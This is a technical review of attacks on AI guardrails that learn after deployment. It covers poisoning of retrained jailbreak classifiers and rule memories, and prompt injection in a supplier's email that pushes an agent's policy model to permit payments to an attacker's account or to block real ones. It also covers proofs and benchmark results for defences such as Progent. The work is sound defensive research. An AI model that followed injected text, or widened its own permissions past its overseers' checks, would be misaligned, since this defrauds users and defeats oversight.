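# Attacks on the update step of AI guardrails that learn from untrusted input

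## Guardrails that learn and the three aims of an attacker

A guardrail is a component outside an AI model that allows or blocks the model's inputs, outputs or actions. The most common kind is a small classifier that reads each message to or from a large language model (LLM) and passes or refuses it. Another kind is a list of permissions for an AI agent, which is an LLM that acts through tools such as an email client or a bank's payment interface. Each action the agent proposes is checked against the list before it is carried out. Companies add guardrails because a model's safety training is expensive to revise and, if someone gets around it, the model has no other defense. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* for the compact classifier that the security company Sangfor supplies to its customers.

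### Why a fixed guardrail falls behind

Most guardrails are not updated after release, while attacks keep changing. Ming and colleagues describe how Sangfor used to update its classifier by hand. One team discovered an attack, analysts categorised it, annotators labelled new examples, and engineers retrained and redeployed the classifier. Each threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks to address, and the staff could handle three or four new scenarios a month, while new variants appeared daily. Some of the inputs the classifier missed were known types of harmful request in a new form, such as a request rewritten in classical Chinese. Others looked ordinary and concerned a harm the classifier had not been trained on, such as help with gambling.

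In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a guardrail that doesn't learn stops attackers that adapt. They put Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, in front of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and sent it harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. About 8% of attacks succeeded when the prompts were prepared beforehand. When an automated attacker called X-Teaming could query the defended system and reword its prompts after seeing the responses, 40% succeeded, compared with 50% without a guardrail. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, another attacker of this type, the classifier made almost no difference (97.9% compared with 98%). These figures depend heavily on the model behind the guardrail. Without a guardrail, X-Teaming succeeded only 15.6% of the time against GLM-5.2, and adding Llama Guard 3 lowered that rate by less than one percentage point.

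Le and colleagues were recommending their own learning system, but a broader test by researchers with no such system to promote supports the same conclusion. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

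One response is to stop seeking an unbreakable guardrail and instead repair a breakable one quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued for this approach to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its designer forbids. They argued that a handful of captured examples can teach a guardrail to block the whole class of jailbreaks those examples belong to. This assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not while the answer is still streaming.

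A guardrail's update step is the procedure by which it changes its own rules, memory or weights in response to data it has received. A learning guardrail is one whose update step runs after deployment. Some of the data it learns from comes from people who want it to fail.

### What changes, how long it lasts, and who can write to it

The shortest-lived change is to a permission policy that expires when a single task ends. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an LLM drafts such a policy from the user's request and proposes revisions as the agent's tools return information. If a revision permits an action the policy did not previously allow, it is an expansion, and an approver (a person or a rule) decides whether it takes effect. Any other revision is a narrowing. Shi and colleagues trust the user's request but assume that an attacker can write anything a tool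 returns, including the text of an email.

A memory of rules persists after the task ends. After each episode, a judge, usually another LLM, reads the record of what the user asked, what the agent did and what its tools returned. If the judge finds harm, the system turns the episode into a rule and retrieves that rule for later tasks, as Le and colleagues' Self-Evolving Defense does. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores the conditions for blocking a request alongside those for allowing a harmless one that resembles it. A bad rule can last until a later update rewrites or deletes it. An outsider can influence the memory through any part of the episode that came from outside, whether a web page, an email or, if the user is hostile, the request itself. A write gate decides what from the episode may enter the memory.

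Retraining changes the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its verdicts, and so affects everyone whose messages pass through it until a better version replaces it. In Peng and colleagues' design, outsiders write the jailbreaks, an LLM writes many variants of each one captured, and the operator trains the classifier on them together with harmless queries. At Sangfor, the raw material includes live traffic and customers' reports. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only submit jailbreaks. The attacker cannot control the harmless examples or the labels, and every submission must pass as a genuine jailbreak, or the pipeline would not pick it up.

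Poisoning is supplying data so that a system learns something the attacker wants, and the poisoning rate is the share of the learning data that the attacker controls. The rate is a poor guide to the attacker's effort. Huang and colleagues calculate it over a training set of 6,000 samples, half of them variants of jailbreaks and half harmless queries. Each captured jailbreak yields about three variants, so an attacker needs only 18 submissions to reach a rate of 1%. The rate is an even poorer guide for a memory, where a single episode can produce a rule. Noor and Jiang (2026) needed only one episode for their attack in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*.

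### An invoice in a supplier's email

A user might ask an assistant to pay the invoice in a supplier's email. At first the guardrail has only the user's request, which doesn't give the amount or the account. Allowing any payment would give the user no protection, and blocking every payment would leave the bill unpaid, so the guardrail has to read the email and then permit a single payment of the amount and to the account given there. What it permits therefore depends on the email, which is the part of this setup that a stranger can most easily write.

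An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads and meant to redirect it. The attacker is a third party working against the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for such injections, includes a case much like the invoice example, in which the user asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file and the injected goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out a flaw in that test. The injected text can overwrite the bill's contents, in which case the assistant fails the task whatever its guardrail does. In the invoice example, therefore, the genuine details stay in the email and the attacker adds to them.

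The invoice is a harder case than the banking example with which Shi and colleagues introduce Progent. In the banking example, the recipient's account number comes from a lookup tool that the developer trusts and that can return only an account number in a set format, whereas in the invoice it comes from free text. If the attacker forges the entire invoice, with a false account number in the proper place, nothing in the email distinguishes it from a real bill. Shi and colleagues treat attacks that stay within what the task requires as out of scope for their defence. This is reasonable, since only a record from elsewhere, such as the account the user paid last time, could expose the forgery.

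An attacker who adds text to the genuine email may want to stop the guardrail from updating. The text presents the message as routine, so the policy still permits whatever it permitted at the start. The attacker may instead want a new permission, such as adding a second account to the list of permitted payees, alongside the supplier's. A third aim is over-restriction, where the text makes the real invoice look like part of a fraud and the guardrail refuses to pay it. If the guardrail keeps a memory, it can refuse again every month, because a rule against payments requested by email also applies to the next invoice.

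What each aim amounts to in practice depends on what the update step changes.

| Aim | Permission policy, one task | Memory of rules | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the updates | The opening policy stays in force | The harmful episode never passes the write gate | The operator never captures the jailbreak, so no retraining follows |
| Add a permission or exemption | The attacker's account becomes a permitted payee | A rule acquires an exception that the attacker can meet | The classifier passes harmful prompts that carry a chosen feature |
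| Force over-restriction | The supplier's account drops off the list | A rule against one fraud covers ordinary payments too | The classifier blocks harmless prompts on a chosen subject |

### Integrity and availability

Spam filters had this trouble long before LLMs, because they retrained on mail that spammers had sent. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, used them to illustrate a taxonomy that Barreno and co-authors had first published in 2006. It sorts attacks along three independent axes:

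- Influence: a causative attack alters what the system learns, while an exploratory attack exploits the mistakes of a finished model.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets hostile input through, while an availability attack keeps legitimate input out.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class. Most real cases lie somewhere between.

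In a causative integrity attack, a spammer might first send innocuous messages that use the same words as a coming advertisement, so that the filter learns to let the advertisement through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer adds words common in ordinary mail to spam, so that the filter starts to block ordinary mail after retraining. Both attacks work only if the filter retrains on the planted messages.

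Attacks on an update step are causative. Adding a permission is an integrity attack and forcing over-restriction is an availability attack, but stopping the updates can be either, depending on what the guardrail permitted at the start. Suppose the invoice guardrail initially permits payment to anyone, and an attacker blocks the update that would restrict payment to the supplier. The guardrail still permits payment to the attacker's account, which is an integrity failure. If it initially permits no payments, blocking the update leaves the supplier unpaid, which is an availability failure.

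Published work raises both integrity and availability concerns. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the integrity concern that hostile text in a tool result may lead Progent's updating LLM to relax its constraints. Noor and Jiang call their attack on Self-Evolving Defense an availability attack. The guardrail kept blocking the original injection but also refused legitimate requests. Availability damage can also lead to integrity damage. Huang and colleagues observe that an operator whose classifier blocks too much harmless traffic may loosen its threshold, which lets more jailbreaks through.

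The older framework, by Barreno and colleagues, assumes that the learner can obtain the true label of each training example, for instance because somebody sorts the mail by hand. This assumption is too favourable to the defender. Once Self-Evolving Defense is in use, it has only its judge's verdicts in place of true labels, and the judge reads text that the attacker may have written, so the attacker can also try to attack the labelling.

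### Measuring the damage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of legitimate requests that the guardrail blocks. On HarmBench, Choi and colleagues compute ASR as the fraction of harmful prompts that the model answers and FRR as the fraction of harmless prompts that it refuses. Neither means much without the other, since a guardrail that blocks everything has an ASR of zero. They therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two kinds of correct decision:

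F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)]

Without a guardrail, a model attacked with PAIR, which repeatedly refines its prompts, has an attack success rate of 91.9% and a false refusal rate of 1.6%, giving an F1 of 15%. A model that refused everything would score zero. F1 is useful for ranking guardrails but less suited to studying poisoning, because it doesn't show which of the two rates changed, and that difference distinguishes an integrity attack from an availability attack. Even the false refusal rate can mislead if it is averaged over all traffic. An attacker who makes a classifier block one narrow subject may barely change the average, which is why Huang and colleagues expect narrow attacks to go unnoticed for longer.

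### Two meanings of "adaptive"

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and in work on guardrails "adaptive" describes two different attackers. One adapts to the guardrail's decisions. X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, send a prompt, observe the response and reword the prompt, up to a fixed number of queries. Nasr and colleagues call for a stronger attacker, who knows the defence's design and devotes substantial resources to beating it. Still, many of the defences they broke, such as special markings around trusted text, do not change during the attack, so they have no update step to corrupt.

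The other attacker adapts to how the guardrail learns and, unlike someone probing a classifier, may want the attack to be detected. Huang and colleagues' attacker needs the operator to notice the jailbreaks, because only captured ones enter the training data. Noor and Jiang's attack requires an injection that works and that the judge then correctly marks as harmful. A low ASR against attackers who reword their prompts is therefore not evidence that a guardrail resists poisoning. In the invoice example, an attacker adapting to the guardrail's decisions would rephrase a transfer request until one went through. An attacker adapting to its learning would be satisfied if a single crude fraud were discovered, provided it resembled the supplier's real invoices closely enough for the new rule to catch them as well.

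## What can be proved about a defence that learns from an adversary

Some proofs about learning defences bound how far an attacker can move a learner with a given amount of planted data. Others assume that the learner may go wrong and bound what a wrong update can permit. Both kinds of proof depend on assumptions that are easier to see in a very simple system than in an LLM-based guardrail.

### Dragging a running mean

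A centroid detector turns each input, such as a request to a web server, into a point in space and keeps a running mean of those points to represent normal traffic. It accepts a new point that lies within a radius r of the mean and raises an alarm for any other. Updating the mean as traffic arrives lets the detector follow gradual changes in normal use, but it also gives anyone who sends traffic some influence over what the detector will accept later. Kloft and Laskov calculated the extent of this influence in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010; journal version 2012).

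The attacker in this model wants the detector to accept a hostile input that currently lies outside the radius r. The attacker knows the algorithm and the current mean, and can send new points but can't change stored ones. The detector rejects any point more than r from the mean, so the best point to plant is exactly r away, on the line towards the hostile input. The mean then moves a little along that line, and the attacker repeats the step until the hostile input falls inside the radius.

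How far each planted point moves the mean depends on its weight. Let D be the displacement in units of r after i attack points, and suppose for now that all the new data comes from the attacker. If each new point x has a fixed weight of 1/n, the mean c changes to

c′ = c + (1/n)(x − c)

Since x lies at distance r from c, every attack point moves the mean by r/n, and so

D = i/n

If the mean instead covers all past data, starting with n honest points, the first attack point has weight 1/(n + 1), the next has 1/(n + 2), and so on. The displacement is then

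D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

because the sum can't exceed the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Turned round, the inequality means that a displacement of D takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) attack points.

If n = 1,000 and a hostile input requires a shift of 5 radii, the attacker needs 5,000 points when the weights are fixed, and about 147,000 when the detector averages over everything it has ever accepted. One more radius would add 1,000 points in the fixed-weight case, but would multiply the total by roughly 2.7 with full memory.

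Kloft and Laskov give a good reason not to use full memory. A detector that has averaged a million points barely reacts to the next thousand, even when the change in traffic is legitimate, and the purpose of updating it was to follow such changes. Full memory's advantage over fixed weights is also much smaller at realistic distances. They measured how far 20 classes of web exploit lay outside the boundary of a detector trained on real requests, and the distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. For a shift of 0.179 radii with n = 1,000, the attacker needs 179 points with fixed weights and about 196 with full memory.

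A more sophisticated rule for discarding stored points did not help either. Kloft and Laskov considered a detector that replaces the stored point nearest to each new one, which keeps the stored data varied. In simulations, the displacement still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and grew faster in spaces with more dimensions. In a test on recorded web traffic, no exploit required the attacker to overwrite more than 35% of the 250 training points.

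### The pull of honest data

An attacker seldom supplies all the data. Suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability v and from honest users otherwise, and that the detector uses fixed weights. An attack point moves the mean 1/n of a radius towards the target. Honest points cluster around the original mean, so an honest point pulls the current mean back by D/n on average. The expected change at each step is therefore

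[v − (1 − v)D] / n

This falls to zero when D = v/(1 − v), and the expected displacement never exceeds that value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can shift the mean by about 0.053 radii, and one who supplies half can shift it by one radius. To achieve the 5-radius shift that took 5,000 points in the earlier example, an attacker would need to supply at least five sixths of the data.

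This guarantee is much stronger than the logarithmic bound, but it needs stronger assumptions. Honest points must be independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change, centred on the original mean and lying within r of it. The detector must also keep accepting honest points after the mean has moved away from some of them, an assumption Kloft and Laskov themselves call "rather artificial". The limit applies to the expected displacement, so a single run can exceed it, although the spread shrinks towards zero as n and the number of steps grow.

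To remove the artificial assumption, Kloft and Laskov added a cutoff. If the share of honest points that the detector rejects rises above a threshold α, the system restores a safe earlier state and switches off learning for a time. For honest data distributed symmetrically around the original mean, the limit becomes

[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

With v = 5% and α = 0.5%, this gives 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. The simpler formula was also accurate in a simulated attack. It predicted that one of the exploits would require 15.2% of the traffic, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Across all 20 exploits, the predicted share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov consider such shares hard to achieve on a busy website, though it might be easy on a quiet one.

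The cutoff helps an attacker who wants to stop the updates, because triggering it stops the detector from learning. In Kloft and Laskov's model, though, an attack that triggers the cutoff has failed. The proof covers attempts to get a hostile input accepted, but not attempts to stop the updates.

None of the guardrails described so far keeps a mean of points in space, so these figures don't apply to them. The reason for the limit still does, which is that honest data pulled the other way at every step. A classifier that retrains on a mixture of jailbreaks and harmless queries has some counterweight of this kind. A memory that turns a single episode into a rule has none when it writes the rule, which helps explain how Noor and Jiang could cause refusals of legitimate requests with one episode.

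### Mistakes that no learner can avoid

Better learners than a running mean can have the same problem. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that no learner avoids it in a related task, automatically generating signatures for network attacks. A signature is a set of n byte patterns, and a string of data is malicious if it contains all of them. The attacker adds decoy patterns to the traffic so that the learner faces r equally plausible candidates for each of the n patterns, and therefore rⁿ possible signatures.

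Venkataraman and colleagues show that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log₂ r mistakes, where n is the number of patterns in the true signature and r is the number of candidates for each pattern. The learner receives a string, classifies it, is then given the correct answer, and may change its signature in any way before the next string. The attacker works on one pattern at a time, sending a string that contains half of the remaining candidates for that pattern and every candidate for the others. The string is malicious if and only if the true pattern is in that half, and everything the learner has seen fits both answers. Whichever answer the learner gives, some possible signature makes it wrong. Each mistake halves the candidates for that pattern, so the attacker can repeat this log₂ r times before moving to the next. With 10 patterns and 16 candidates for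 each, the attacker can force at least 40 mistakes.

A learner that makes random choices still makes at least half as many mistakes in expectation. The bound is close to the best possible, because the existing Winnow algorithm makes at most on the order of n(log r + log n) mistakes.

The attacker can force far more errors if the operator will tolerate only one kind. If the learner must never block a harmless string, the attacker can make it miss n(r − 1) malicious ones, or 150 in the example. If it must never miss a malicious string, the attacker can make it block rⁿ − 1 harmless ones, or about 1.1 trillion. The second number is so much larger because the learner gets less information from a harmless string, which shows only that at least one true pattern is missing, than from a malicious string, which contains them all.

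Like the framework of Barreno and colleagues, these results assume that every label is correct. They also assume that the true signature stays fixed, which is why the learner eventually stops making mistakes. If the attacker could keep changing the signature, the mistakes could continue indefinitely. Suppose the learner only has to be right about attacks and about harmless traffic that occurs regularly, and at most half of the true patterns ever appear together in such traffic. For learners that add up weighted evidence from each pattern, the number of mistakes the theorem guarantees then drops from 40 to 4. Attacks that look nothing like ordinary use are therefore easier to learn safely. The fraudulent invoice is harder because the attacker models it on a real one.

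### Progent's rules and its update loop

If some wrong lessons are unavoidable, a defender can try to limit the harm they do. Progent takes this approach with permission policies. An LLM proposes changes to the policy, and a check that doesn't depend on the LLM determines which changes may take effect automatically.

Each rule in a Progent policy names one tool, states whether the rule allows or forbids a call to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. For the invoice, with S as the supplier's account number, two rules might be:

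- allow *read_email* when the sender is the supplier
- allow *send_money* when the recipient is S and the amount is $480

Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. Each rule also has a priority and a fallback. When the system blocks a call, the fallback determines whether it ends the run, asks the user, or returns a message that lets the agent try something else. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks the rules for that tool in order of priority, with forbidding rules before allowing ones if priorities are equal. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule's conditions hold, the system blocks the call.

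With this default, we can state exactly what a policy P permits. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls, including their arguments, that P allows. A call is in A(P) only if a rule explicitly allows it, so calls to a tool that no rule mentions are outside the set, even if an attacker installed the tool.

Shi and colleagues divide the policy into two parts. People write general rules that hold for every task, such as a ban on deleting a database, and no update touches these. An LLM writes the rules for the task at hand from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. Once the agent is running, the task rules can change as follows:

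1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the call runs only if it belongs to A(P).
2. An LLM decides whether the result of this call might require a change of policy. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
3. If the answer is yes, an LLM reads the result alongside the current policy and proposes a new policy P′.
4. A solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy permits nothing that the old one blocked.
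5. If so, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. If not, it is an expansion and takes effect only if the approver accepts it.

The second step keeps hostile text in the result away from the decision to update, but this protection is partial. The agent may have chosen the current call's arguments after reading a hostile result earlier in the task, so an attacker's words could still reach this LLM through a search term or a web address.

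The fourth step needs a solver because the wording of two policies doesn't reliably show what they permit. Deleting a forbidding rule can enlarge A(P), and adding an allowing rule can leave it unchanged if a forbidding rule with higher priority covers the same calls. The solver therefore looks for a tool name and a set of arguments that P′ allows and P blocks. If no such call exists, P′ is a narrowing. If the solver runs out of time or can't decide, the system has to treat the change as an expansion, or the guarantee fails.

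The 2025 version of Progent used a solver only to warn people who wrote two overlapping rules for the same tool. Its instructions let the updating LLM widen the policy as well as narrow it, and in the fully automatic setting the LLM's proposals took effect by default. The only protection against a bad expansion in that setting was the LLM's own judgement. The 2026 revision compares A(P′) with A(P) before a proposal takes effect.

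### Monotonic confinement

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Let P₀ be the opening policy and P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ the policies in force after each later step. If the approver accepts no expansion, then

A(Pₖ) ⊆ … ⊆ A(P₂) ⊆ A(P₁) ⊆ A(P₀)

The proof goes step by step. If a step has no update, the permitted set stays the same. If the solver classifies a proposed update as a narrowing, the new set lies inside the old one. If the solver classifies it as an expansion, the approver by assumption doesn't accept it, and the old policy remains. In every case the new set is contained in the old one, so every set in the chain is contained in A(P₀). Because a call runs only if the current policy permits it, every agent call that runs during the task belongs to A(P₀).

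If the approver accepts an expansion at step j, the same argument applies from that step, so every permitted set lies inside A(Pⱼ) until the next expansion.

The proof assumes nothing about how the updating LLM behaves, so the result holds even if an attacker controls the LLM's output completely. The bounds on a running mean, by contrast, depended on the attacker's share of the data. The proof does assume that the solver is correct, that no call can bypass the check, and that a call's name and arguments accurately describe what the tool will do.

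In the invoice example, suppose the initial policy only allows the agent to read the supplier's email. The agent reads it, and the LLM proposes allowing a payment of $480 to S. The solver finds that the old policy blocked this payment, so the proposal is an expansion and goes to the approver. The approver accepts it. If the email also contains an attacker's text, that text may now cause the LLM to make further proposals. In the following table, X is the attacker's account.

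| Proposed change to the policy | A call that is newly permitted | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Allow $480 to X as well as to S | $480 to X | The approver decides |
| Raise the amount for S to $4,800 | $4,800 to S | The approver decides |
| Allow $480 to X in place of S | $480 to X | The approver decides |
| Remove the permission to pay S | None | The change takes effect automatically |

Replacing S with X shows why the definition of an expansion has to be exact. The old and new policies each permit one payment, so a check that counted permissions, or looked for a strictly larger set, would miss the change. The subset test detects the expansion, even though the new policy no longer permits the payment to S, because the payment to X is in A(P′) but not in A(P).

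### Where the guarantee stops

An approver can be wrong, and each approval, even a mistaken one, raises the ceiling that the theorem guarantees. A rule that accepts every request makes the guarantee meaningless, and a rule that rejects every request leaves the bill in the example unpaid. A person does better than either rule when the request is plainly odd, such as a second payee for a single invoice, but may well approve a wholly forged invoice.

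The theorem also does not cover harm inside the permitted set, and the size of that set depends on the opening policy. Suppose the opening policy in the invoice case allows payment to any account, so that the task can proceed without an approver. An attacker's text may then persuade the LLM to restrict payments to the attacker's account, X. The solver accepts the change because "X only" is narrower than "any account". The policy now permits the theft and blocks the real payment, although every step satisfied the theorem. Shi and colleagues' banking example also starts by allowing payment to any account, but its account number comes from a trusted lookup.

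Even a tight policy can permit some attacks. A(P) is a set of individual calls, so a policy that permits a payment of $480 to S also permits a second identical payment, unless an update withdraws the permission after the first. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who steers an agent towards one of several products the user would find acceptable. They also exclude attacks on the agent's messages to the user, because the policy governs only tool calls.

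The last row of the table shows needless narrowing. If hostile text makes the invoice look fraudulent, the LLM may propose to withdraw the permission to pay S. This proposal takes effect without approval because it permits nothing new. An attacker could even get every permission withdrawn, since a policy that permits nothing is a subset of every other policy. Restoring a permission counts as an expansion and needs approval. This weakness is inferred from the algorithm, and Shi and colleagues do not report such an attack. The same rule that makes confinement provable therefore guards against one of an attacker's three aims but makes another, over-restriction, rather easy to pursue. The damage lasts until the task ends and the policy expires.

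A looser rule would compare each proposal with the opening policy instead of the current one. The system could then restore a permission that an earlier update had removed, and every call would still belong to A(P₀). But an attacker could reverse a protective narrowing just as easily. In the example with the permissive start, an attacker whose text arrived after the policy had settled on S could reopen it to all accounts without approval. The stricter rule prevents this, but it also makes mistaken narrowings hard to undo. Sending narrowings to the approver as well would avoid that problem, but it would interrupt users whenever the policy changed, and few would put up with that for long.

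### Policies with no such check

Conseca, another design for controlling agents, avoids hostile updates by keeping outside text away from the policy. An LLM writes a policy for each task from the user's request and other trusted context, and ordinary code then checks every action the agent proposes against it. An injected email can still mislead the agent, but it can't change the policy. In the invoice example, the LLM might find the supplier's usual account in a trusted record of past payments. The trusted context could not include the email, so the policy couldn't be fitted to the amount on this bill. No solver compares the policy with an earlier one that people have accepted, either. A policy that is too generous stays that way for the whole task. Conseca also checks actions one at a time, so an attacker may still lead the agent through a harmful sequence of steps that each look acceptable.

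In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) let the policy change during the task and rely on models to control the changes. They recognise that with changing policies "the policy mechanism itself becomes part of the attack surface". Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planner (an LLM) draws up the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of the arguments each call may take and where they should come from. A validator compares each proposed call with this plan. An isolator, also an LLM, reads every tool's output and marks instructions that conflict with the user's request, and a program masks them before the text enters the agent's memory.

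When a tool call departs from the plan, the validator approves it if the tool only reads data. If the tool changes data or deals with a third party, an LLM judges whether the call serves the user's original purpose. If it does, the system adds the call to the plan. Otherwise the system asks the user, which Li and colleagues counted as a refusal in their tests.

Li and colleagues' slides give an example in which a user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack, using details in a message. The message refers the agent to a website for the colleague's contact details. Opening the website isn't in the plan, but the validator allows it as a read operation. The agent then tries to add the colleague to a channel, which isn't in the plan either, and the LLM approves this because the request is in the message. Both changes help the user, and both would count as expansions under Progent's definition.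 A fixed plan would have failed here, which is a fair argument for letting policies expand.

Automatically approving reads is the more questionable of the two decisions. Shi and colleagues warn that a read-only tool can be risky when the data is private, such as a health record. A request for a web page also sends out the address, and an attacker can arrange for it to contain information from the user's files. An LLM approves other calls, and it takes account of what the tools have returned, so the safety of its approval depends on the isolator having already removed everything hostile. Progent would have the same weakness if its approver were an LLM reading the same text. The solver would still identify every expansion, but a model that the attacker might have influenced would decide whether to accept it.

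Li and colleagues measured the effects of this flexibility by adding the parts one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent on AgentDojo. With the planner alone, so that the policy never changed, the agent completed 43.2% of tasks when there was no attack, and 2.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding the validator raised completion to 58.5% and the attack success rate to 5.4%. Adding the isolator as well cut the attack success rate to 1.4% and hardly changed completion, so on these attacks the full system was both safer and more useful than a fixed policy. But the improvement in safety came from an LLM that recognised the injections in the benchmark, and nothing like A(P₀) bounds what happens when it misses one.

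## Experiments on permission policies rewritten during a task

Monotonic confinement limits an attacker only while the approver refuses expansions. In most of their experiments, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion to simulate a user who approves requests without much thought. The solver then does not affect the result, because narrowings and expansions both take effect. These experiments therefore measure how well an LLM revises a policy when an attacker may have written part of what it reads.

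### AgentDojo and two versions of the results

AgentDojo, the main benchmark in this work, simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel-booking service, and an office suite with email, a calendar and files. Each of these four environments has its own user tasks and attacker goals. There are 97 user tasks, and pairing each one with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 attack cases. The agent calls simulated tools that change simulated records, and a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The standard injected text is the same whatever the defence, so it tests a guardrail against an attacker who doesn't adapt.

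In the August 2025 version of the Progent paper, GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy model, the LLM that writes and updates the policy. Progent cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 41.2% (259 successful attacks) to 2.2% (14). With no attack present, the agent completed 76.3% of tasks with Progent and 79.4% without a guardrail. The 2026 revision, which also used GPT-4o in both roles, reports that ASR fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

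The lower figure in the revision may be due to a change in the test cases rather than an improvement in Progent. The revision leaves out two injected goals in the travel suite that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could change it without needing an injection. The 2025 results cover all 140 travel cases, which account for 8 of the 14 successful attacks. If all 8 pursued the two excluded goals, which is only a guess, the 2025 system would have scored 6 out of 589, or 1.0%, with no change to its design.

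Scoring can also affect the ASR. For one injected goal in the Slack suite, AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the attacker's tool call appears in the record, even when the policy blocked it. Shi and colleagues corrected these cases by hand. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses the problem more systematically with a second ASR, which counts an attack as failed if the policy denied every identifiable call it needed. Rerunning Progent with the original scoring may therefore give a higher ASR for the same behaviour.

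Progent did somewhat less well on Agent Security Bench, which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. The 2025 version reports that ASR fell from 70.35% to 7.35%, and the revision reports that it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Policies written by hand by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the ASR to zero.

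### What updating adds to a fixed policy

The 2025 version includes a comparison in which GPT-4o wrote the initial policy and never revised it. The initial policy alone accounted for most of the reduction in attack success rate, lowering it to 3.8%, or 24 successful attacks. Updating the policy prevented 10 more and raised the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 68 to 74 out of 97.

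Nearly all of this benefit came from two suites. On Slack, the number of completed tasks rose from 13 of 21 (61.9%) to 19 (90.5%), compared with 20 when the agent had no guardrail. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content and found no Slack task that specifies everything the agent needs. In one, the user asks the agent to invite someone whose email address is on her website. A frozen policy can't include that address, so it may block the invitation.

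In the banking suite, updating the policy lowered the ASR from 9.7% to 2.8% (from 14 to 4 successful attacks out of 144) and raised the number of completed tasks from 12 to 14 out of 16. The ASR probably fell because updates narrowed the policy. For a task like the invoice example, GPT-4o may have restricted payments only loosely until the agent had read the bill. In the travel and workspace suites, the agent completed one fewer task in each with updates, and updating prevented only one attack across both.

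These gains depended on which LLM wrote the policy. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other LLMs in that role, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The table gives the results across all four suites, with completion measured without an attack.

| Policy model | ASR, frozen | ASR, updating | Tasks completed, frozen | Tasks completed, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 2.2% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
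| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 2.9% | 71.1% | 76.3% |
| o3-mini | 3.2% | 6.7% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 8.1% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.5% | 13.8% | 60.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 19.4% | 61.9% | 64.9% |

With four of the six models, updating made the guardrail less secure. The attack success rate with a frozen policy was low for all of them, and lowest for Llama, so even the weaker models could write a reasonably safe policy from the user's request alone. They made the policy less safe when they revised it after reading hostile text. With Llama, successful Slack attacks rose from 0 to 37 out of 105. Across all suites, updating with Llama led to 3 more completed tasks and 109 more successful attacks.

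These were AgentDojo's standard injections, which address the agent and don't mention a policy. Evidently, text that could redirect an agent could also get a weak policy model to permit the resulting actions. An operator who switches to a cheaper policy model could therefore lose more protection than the results with frozen policies suggest.

The 2026 revision reports an attack success rate below 5% for every policy model tested. The approver accepted every expansion in that experiment, so the improvement can't have come from the solver.

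### Text aimed at the policy model

Shi and colleagues also tested attacks that target the update step. In the 2025 version, they wrote three by hand. One discourages updating, one asks in general terms for the permissions the attack needs, and one asks for permission to use named tools. The next table compares their success rates with those of the standard injection. GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy model in every case.

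| Suite (attack cases) | Frozen: standard injection | Updating: standard injection | Updating: discourage updates | Updating: general request | Updating: named tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (144) | 9.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Slack (105) | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Travel (140) | 6.4% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Workspace (240) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
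| All (629) | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

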